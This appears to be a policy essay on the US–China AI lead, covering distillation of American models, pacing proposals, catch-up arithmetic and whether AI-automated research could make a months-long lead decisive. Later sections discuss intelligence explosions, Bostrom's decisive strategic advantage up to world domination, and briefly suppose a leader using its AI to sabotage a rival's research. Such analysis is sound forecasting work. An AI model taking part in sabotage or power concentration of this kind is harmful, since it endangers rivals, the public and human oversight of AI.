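Companies can also release a model but withhold part of its capability. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later model in the restricted line, Anthropic reports most scores for the public version, Fable 5.2, with safeguards switched on. Those scores are right for comparing what customers can buy, but they may understate what Anthropic's own staff can do, particularly in fields where the safeguards block requests.

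### What would companies have to disclose?

To measure an internal lead, outsiders would need to know when each of a company's record-setting internal models first reached its level of capability, and how it scored on a test also run on other companies' models. They could then draw the same staircases as for public models and measure the distance between them. The companies would not have to release the models or explain how they built them.

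Anthropic has disclosed part of this for Mythos Preview. It gave the date of first internal use, 24 February, and a score on its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are internal, and few overlap with the tests run on other companies' models, so Anthropic warns that the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. It also didn't give a score for the 24 February version, so the date and the score belong to different versions and can't be plotted as a single point.

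Shared tests would have to use the same tasks for every company. According to a footnote to the Mythos 5.2 results, each company's scores on the hacking benchmark CyScenarioBench are based on different tasks. The tests would also have to be hard enough to measure the strongest models precisely. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy to do this for Mythos Preview, which is one reason for the wide margin of error in that model's score. Companies would also have to publish enough results, because Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if it has results on at least four benchmarks.

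An outside tester with access to several companies could avoid most of these problems. Epoch AI and METR both tested Mythos Preview before its release, and METR later saw results from Anthropic's unreleased models. To measure a lead, a single tester would have to run the same tasks on the best internal models of at least two companies at about the same time. It could then publish the lag and keep the scores confidential. Testing only American companies would show which of them was ahead, but measuring America's lead over China in internal models would require Chinese developers to agree to the same tests.

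Companies that consider current scores too sensitive to publish could release them six months later. The delayed scores could still correct the historical record, but a government couldn't use them to measure the current lead.

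## Would the lead last if the leader slowed down?

Many people in the debate over slowing AI treat the American lead over China as a budget, so that a country seven months ahead can give up at most seven months of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down, or "pace" themselves, so that safety work can keep up. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The budget limits the second step, since he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

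That budget looks too small for its purpose. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the Chinese lag has averaged only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A leader that halved its speed would lose a seven-month lead in 14 months. To delay a capability by a full year, it would have to run at half speed for two years, and by then the follower would be five months ahead.

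This arithmetic assumes that the follower keeps its speed when the leader slows down. If much of the follower's speed depends on the leader, the lead will last longer.

### What happens if the leader stops?

Suppose a leader has been gaining 14 ECI points a year, with a follower seven months and 8.2 points behind, and then stops completely.

An independent follower that also gains 14 points a year draws level after seven months and keeps going. A follower that only copies slows down as it runs out of things to copy. If it closes the gap at a rate of one seventh a month, the rule used earlier for a follower that learns from the leader, the share of the gap left after t months is

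exp(−t/7)

About 37% of the gap, or 3 points, is left after seven months, and 18% is left after a year. This follower keeps getting closer to the leader but never overtakes it.

Real followers do some of both. Let s be the home-grown share of the follower's speed, meaning the share it would keep if it had nobody to copy. If copying supplies the rest and the lag has settled at seven months, the follower closes (1 − s)/7 of the gap each month by copying. Once the leader stops, the follower draws level after

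7 × ln(1/s) / (1 − s) months

| Home-grown share of the follower's speed | Gap left after seven months | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 7 months |
| 75% | 12% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 21% | 9.7 months |
| 25% | 30% | 12.9 months |
| 0% | 37% | Never |

Gan describes a hypothetical follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. This corresponds to a home-grown share of about a fifth.

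The follower's dependence on the leader matters even more if the leader slows down without stopping. The follower can overtake only if the leader's speed falls below the follower's home-grown speed. If the follower's home-grown share is 50% and the leader drops to three quarters of its old speed, the lead shrinks to half as many points and stays there for as long as the leader keeps that pace. Against an independent follower, the leader would lose its lead in 28 months after the same slowdown.

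All of this assumes the follower's own effort stays constant. A government that saw a chance to take the lead might spend more on AI, which would speed up its home-grown progress while the leader was slowing down.

### How much of China's progress is home-grown?

A LessWrong post of December 2026 argues that "How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing. It separates capability that Chinese developers built themselves from capability they derived from American models. ChinaTalk draws a similar distinction and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the actual lag, if it couldn't follow closely behind American developers.

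ChinaTalk calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Distillation is one form of it. Chinese developers can also adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same specialised training data for much less. They may learn from blog posts, gossip or theft too.

The two lags suggest different dates for China catching up and pulling ahead. Suppose China's home-grown capability follows the American path 13 to 14 months late, but copying keeps its models only seven months behind. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers could match the last American models in about seven months by copying them. They could pull ahead only when their home-grown capability passed that level, six or seven months later. That lead would be long enough for one extra year of the kind Amodei wants, but not two.

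I doubt copied and home-grown progress are this separate. A developer that distils a strong model can use the resulting model as the starting point for its own training, or use it in research. Some of what China copied before the stop would therefore speed up its home-grown progress afterwards, and it would overtake in less than 13 months.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months is also uncertain. It builds on IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead from computing power alone, of which distillation recovers about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk notes that IFP had little evidence for the 6.5-month figure and relied partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. In one experiment of this kind, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose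 from 14.6% to 45.8%. A weak model can evidently learn a lot from a strong one, but a model already close to the frontier may gain much less.

Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the Chinese lag, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The forecast by DeepSeek staff, which news reports turned into "nine months", started from the same three-to-six-month range.

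### What is known about distillation?

Distillation saves a follower the most computing power where the leader's own training uses the most. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train directly on the solutions that the leader's model found and skip much of the search for them.

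American companies and agencies have published figures on how much data Chinese developers collected. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by the Chinese company MiniMax. In September, it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, in a campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

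On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and claims that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), that figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

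China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that the whole industry uses, and said that American developers had themselves disclosed using it on Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Tom's Hardware writes that several leading Chinese laboratories, which it does not name, deny owing their progress to distillation.

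The ministry's defence concedes that distillation is common, so the real dispute is about permission and scale. Neither side has published what matters for pacing, which is how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the American data. Message counts are a poor substitute. Alibaba apparently collected far more from Anthropic than anyone else did, yet Moonshot had the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's September data. (Anthropic sees only its own traffic, though, and Alibaba may not have used all the data yet.)

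"The core" is probably too strong. Stanford researcher Graham Webster insists in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that "there is real innovation going on". AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives the example of DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a technique that makes models more efficient.

*The Imitation Trap* also has some of the best evidence that there is a limit to how far copying can take a lab, because it comes from a Chinese company with no reason to flatter American ones. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he told staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

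### Cutting off the supply

To make distillation harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI found that its own testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

If distillation accounts for half of China's catching up, Chinese models released in 2027 should be noticeably further behind. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and ChinaTalk points to a gap in them that is hard to close. When a customer uses Claude to write software, many of the steps, such as editing files and running tests, run on the customer's machine. A Chinese developer can record those steps, check the finished code and train on what worked, without seeing Claude's reasoning. ChinaTalk also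 thinks programming is where Chinese developers have copied most.

Access to chips tightened at about the same time, so it would be difficult to tell what caused a longer lag in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips.

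China can't easily replace those chips. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated that China's total AI computing power was equivalent to 2.5 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. That included smuggled Nvidia chips and weaker Nvidia models imported legally. Huawei's best chip was slightly worse for training than one of those weaker models, the H20, and much of Chinese production still relied on parts stockpiled from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's aggregate computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the companies that these controls restrict, but ChinaTalk's estimates also suggest that China would struggle to replace Nvidia's chips.

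Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with fewer chips has more reason to make up for the shortage with better methods, but it can run fewer experiments to find them. ChinaTalk sees no good reason to expect such a developer to find improvements faster, and adds that Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

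Chip controls and distillation defences both lengthen the lag today, but they would have different effects if the leader slowed down. Chip controls reduce the follower's home-grown speed, which determines whether it can overtake at all. Distillation defences mainly slow its approach to a level the leader has already reached. In the stopped-leader example, cutting the home-grown share from 50% to 25% means the follower takes over three months longer to catch up, with the same starting lag.

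### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so losing half of that power reduces the lead less than one might expect. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so each halving would shorten the lead by about three and a quarter months.

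If American companies gave up half their computing power, their lead would still be almost ten months before accounting for distillation. If distillation always removes 6.5 months of the lead, about three months would remain, and if it always removes half, nearly five would. Halving their computing power again would reduce those figures to zero and about three months, so a deep cut is much riskier than a moderate one.

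A one-off cut also delays progress only once. Each halving adds a delay of three and a quarter months, so a year's delay would require a 13-fold cut, which would use up nearly all of the 16-fold advantage. Limits on using AI to do AI research might slow progress more, but we can't estimate by how much from IFP's figures.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies spend longer testing finished models before releasing them. Suppose copying American models shortens China's lag by six months, and American companies delay every release by another six. Chinese developers then wait six months longer for each new model to learn from. Their lag in released models may hardly change, while their lag behind the models inside American companies may grow. This protects the lead better than a limit on computing power, but as ChinaTalk acknowledges, it isn't pacing. Capability inside the companies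 would grow as fast as before, so the delay would do little to prevent an accident with an unreleased model.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Some people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down couldn't tell Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, how big it should be. She concluded that their implicit answer was "the larger, the better". She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because no lead will ever feel safe.

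To support this, Qian examines the hidden advantages that people attribute to China. On talent, she cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace advanced chips. Chinese developers also train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet as everyone else. Qian argues that neither talent nor electricity would matter much over the length of a slowdown, and that the fear is more psychological than technical.

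There will always be something to add to that fear. Webster points out that some users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without anyone's permission, and for them China may already be ahead.

Those who want a wider lead reasonably reply that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or how quickly it would shrink, so every extra month is a margin against error. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible to give them "breathing room" for pacing, and Anthropic's May 2026 paper described the main task as not making it easier for China to catch up. Neither argument requires a threshold. But as Qian complains, without one the argument for more margin is as strong at 14 months as at seven.

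Her objection has less force against people who would slow down and widen the lead at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He would keep export controls in place meanwhile and does not ask for a longer lead first. Donald Trump, by contrast, opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", a remark Kumari (2026) quotes from Reuters in *AI slow down*. On that view, it's hard to see how any lead would be large enough to justify slowing down.

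Some hawkish rhetoric supports slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he were right, the United States could slow down without being overtaken. mtslive's *America First* makes this argument, suggesting that pacing American models would probably also slow open models elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks that China's dependence on American help should change the minds of people who believe the United States can't slow down. Bessent's "never" is too strong, since Chinese developers make some progress on their own. But opponents of pacing can't consistently claim both that China only copies and that it would overtake a leader that paused.

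A wider lead could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. If he is right, Amodei's second and third steps conflict, because keeping the lead as large as possible helps democracies slow down alone but gives China less reason to join them.

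## Could a lead of months become decisive once AI does AI research?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares the lag between the two leading AI projects with the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With a four-month lag and a one-month takeoff, the leader would finish three months before its rival began. If the takeoff lasted five years instead, the two projects' takeoffs would overlap for 56 of the leader's 60 months.

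A leader that completed the takeoff alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a level of superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) contrasts this with the view of sceptics, who expect imitation, mobile capital and organisational limits to erode any lead as long as progress is continuous. Both sides can accept Bostrom's arithmetic, but they disagree about how long a takeoff would last and whether the lag would stay the same throughout.

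### Can AI improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

Forethought tries to estimate the speed of a takeoff that depends on software alone. Its model begins when AI systems can do every task in AI software research, from choosing the questions to testing the new systems. The chips that trained such a system can then run copies of it. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and it expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first automated researchers might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

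Progress would probably speed up at first. Whether it kept accelerating would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Forethought gives the example of a single automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

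If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, three quarters of the time the first doubling took. If each later doubling shortens by the same ratio, the doubling times add up to eight months, and the model predicts infinite progress by then. In reality some physical limit would stop progress, but Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to lie just above human ability.

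The dividing line is whether each doubling needs more or less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought expresses this as the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

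Forethought estimates r from past growth in research effort and efficiency. For image recognition, its median estimate is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming. These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, so Forethought raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers could test ideas on more chips each year, and researchers with a fixed stock could not.

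The final range includes values on both sides of the dividing line. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely", but several of its adjustments are guesses, and moderately different guesses would favour the opposite conclusion.

### A rival four months behind at ten times today's pace

Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles every six months, which is a 1.6-fold gain in four months. At ten times that pace, it would double every 18 days and grow about 100-fold in four months, after nearly seven doublings. A leader four months ahead could then run 100 times as many copies of an equally capable AI system as its rival on the same number of chips. On the ECI, a four-month lead at ten times the recent pace would be a gap of 47 points, more than the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

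That pace might not last, depending on r. The table compares two developers that have equal numbers of chips and don't copy each other. The rival automates its research four months after the leader, at the same level of capability, and each developer's first doubling after that takes a month.

| Returns to research, r | Each doubling compared with the last | Leader's software advantage when the rival automates | Advantage eight months later |
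|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 5× | 1.4× |
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | 7.6× | 2.1× |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 16× | 16× |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | As large as physical limits allow | None, if both have reached the limit |

When r is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks quickly because the leader is slowing down while the rival speeds up. When r is 2, the leader completes all its doublings in 3.4 months and reaches the limit before the rival has started. But the rival reaches the same limit about four months later.

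A software explosion could therefore give the leader overwhelming superiority for a few months without making it permanent. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to entrench itself during those months, with little time to build anything. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 15 months or more for a data centre. Very capable AI might shorten those times, but at first the leader would depend on existing machines. It could perhaps use them to sabotage its rival's research.

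Training times could also slow the leader. If each new system takes two months to train, the leader can train only two successive generations in four months. Forethought replies that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but a delay of a few months would let this rival begin its own takeoff during the leader's.

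### When does a head start become permanent?

A temporary lead in AI could also become permanent through the economy. In Sytsma's model, published by the research organisation RAND, one of two blocs of countries has a decisive economic advantage if its lead in income reinforces itself until the other bloc can no longer restore the balance.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Better AI is easier to put to use, experience using it improves it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads, markets fill up, and the follower builds its own hardware.

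When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the gaps grow. Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. After the leader's initial head start has faded,

change in x per year = a·x + b·z

change in z per year = c·x + d·z

- a is negative if the follower catches up in technology, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh this.
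- b measures how much the leader's technology improves through wider use.
- c measures how much better technology widens use.
- d is negative, because the follower eventually adopts AI too.

The blocs converge if a + d is below zero and a × d is greater than b × c. Otherwise the gaps grow. The second condition means that a lead can become permanent even when the follower is good at copying, but only if experience from deployment improves the leader's AI faster than copying closes the gap.

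Scarce hardware can reverse the result. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a and d are both −0.15, b is 0.2 and c is 0.4. If hardware were plentiful, the blocs would diverge, because b × c (0.08) is greater than a × d (0.0225). But the leader doesn't have enough chips to deploy its AI as widely as it wants, and it can't convert income into new chips quickly enough to escape the limit, so the gap slowly shrinks. With faster reinvestment, the same shortage would protect the leader, because the poorer bloc could not afford to keep up.

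Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying parameter values. The leader and follower converged in about a fifth of them, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or 24. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When capital adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with the shorter head start and 62% with the longer one.

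A few extra months of lag can decide the outcome in Bostrom's comparison but not in Sytsma's model, because its equations are linear apart from the hardware limit. Doubling every gap doubles every rate of change, so whether a lead grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size.

Four fifths of the runs diverged, but that share depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, so it doesn't mean divergence is 80% likely. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of the runs would be expected to start with a self-reinforcing technology gap. The ranges for b and c are 0 to 1 because nobody has data on them. The upper limit for a comes from Forethought's estimates, so the two models don't support each other independently.

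The value of a was also positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold income gap. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach it, which leaves more time to respond than a takeoff lasting a few months. But responding late helped mainly when a was negative. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of the cases with it.

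### What could hold the leader back?

Forethought and Sytsma include different obstacles, so neither model alone is a complete test of whether a lead would run away.

| Counter-force | Forethought | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and leaks | Not modelled, because there is no rival | Combined in one rate at which the technology gap closes |
| Diminishing returns to research | Central to the model | No separate term |
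| Limits on experiments | Lower the estimate of r | No separate term |
| Limited chips | Total stock stays fixed | Limit deployment, but can protect the leader |
| Time to train new systems | Discussed outside the basic model | Not modelled |
| Slow deployment in the economy | Not modelled | Included |

Forethought's model can show that the leader's software improves very quickly, but not that the rival stays behind. If the rival obtained a stolen copy of the leader's AI model, it could immediately run many copies to do research. The theft would have to be recent, though, because at ten times today's pace of progress, a model stolen a month ago would be as outdated as a ten-month-old model is now.

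Leaked ideas would help a rival less directly, but Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use at least some of its methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that Anthropic had censored the causes of its recent acceleration partly to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Distillation would help rivals less if the leader used its best models only internally, where outsiders could not collect their answers.

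Sytsma includes imitation but assumes that it closes the same share of the gap each year, however large the gap becomes. A follower far behind might close a larger share, since it has more to learn. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could then become very large but finite, rather than grow without limit.

Sytsma models slow deployment on the smartphone, which took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of people. Slow adoption would delay the income from better AI, but it would do less to slow a software explosion, because a company can use a new model in its own research without finding customers for it. A leading country could therefore be far ahead in AI capability before its economy had changed much.

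### Has the loop begun?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where estimates of how much AI speeds up research rose during 2026. *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note on the page for METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone still more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In the spring, Todd had used a lower estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power.

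Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In February, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put the average gain at about 12 times. These are informal polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey in its February risk report. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

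By November, METR had evidence of that kind of acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) finds a near-doubling, based partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic's redactions make this hard to check.

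Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, which may mean that some of Anthropic's improvement was catching up. If so, 1.9 exaggerates how much the frontier as a whole sped up.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important and the compute for experiments doesn't change, researchers' productivity has to be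 multiplied by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but it is only weak confirmation because she assumed that AI doubled progress. She acknowledges that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

Anthropic's own estimates have been lower than METR's. Mowshowitz says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

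Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. The answer could depend on the baseline. METR compares recent progress with a period that it thinks may have been unusually slow, so progress could be twice as fast as in that period and still fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

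Even a confirmed doubling would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun. In Forethought's model, progress speeds up when AI takes over research whether r is above or below 1, but the pace keeps rising afterwards only if r is above 1. A year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which case applies, especially as people were still running the research. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

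METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

The forecasts depend heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. According to Todd, the default model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put takeoff about two years after the point when AI made progress 1.2 times as fast. That forecast dates from the spring, before METR's assessment, and Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that returns to research stay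 high, which the evidence can't yet show.

### What has close rivalry tested so far?

Since 2023, rivals have usually been able to follow a leader whose research depends mostly on people, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1-preview. They also kept up when the frontier's measured pace nearly doubled in 2024. This counts against the idea that any jump in capability or pace stops rivals from following.

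Until now, companies with different models could hire researchers of similar ability, so being a few months behind in models didn't make a company much slower at research. Once AI does most of the research, the company with the better model also has the better researchers, and it doesn't have to let anyone else use them. That removes one of the main reasons rivals have stayed close.

Methods also spread between companies through papers, gossip and new employees, and that may not speed up much either. If a method still takes four months to spread this way, a leader moving at ten times today's pace would by then have made what now counts as 40 months of progress. A follower with its own automated researchers might copy faster, but no two companies have yet competed under those conditions. The AI assistance that METR found at Anthropic is an early test at most, and the public can't compare internal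 models well enough to see whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up equally.

Past competition suggests how large the lead might be when full automation begins. If the top two American companies were still about three weeks apart, as they were on public scores in September 2026, the runner-up would begin its own takeoff a fifth of the way through the leader's, even if r is 2. A Chinese developer six months behind would begin only after the leader's takeoff had ended, unless it copied or stole some of the leader's work. Several American companies would therefore probably take off at nearly the same time, but one country could still be months behind the other when a lead of that length mattered most.
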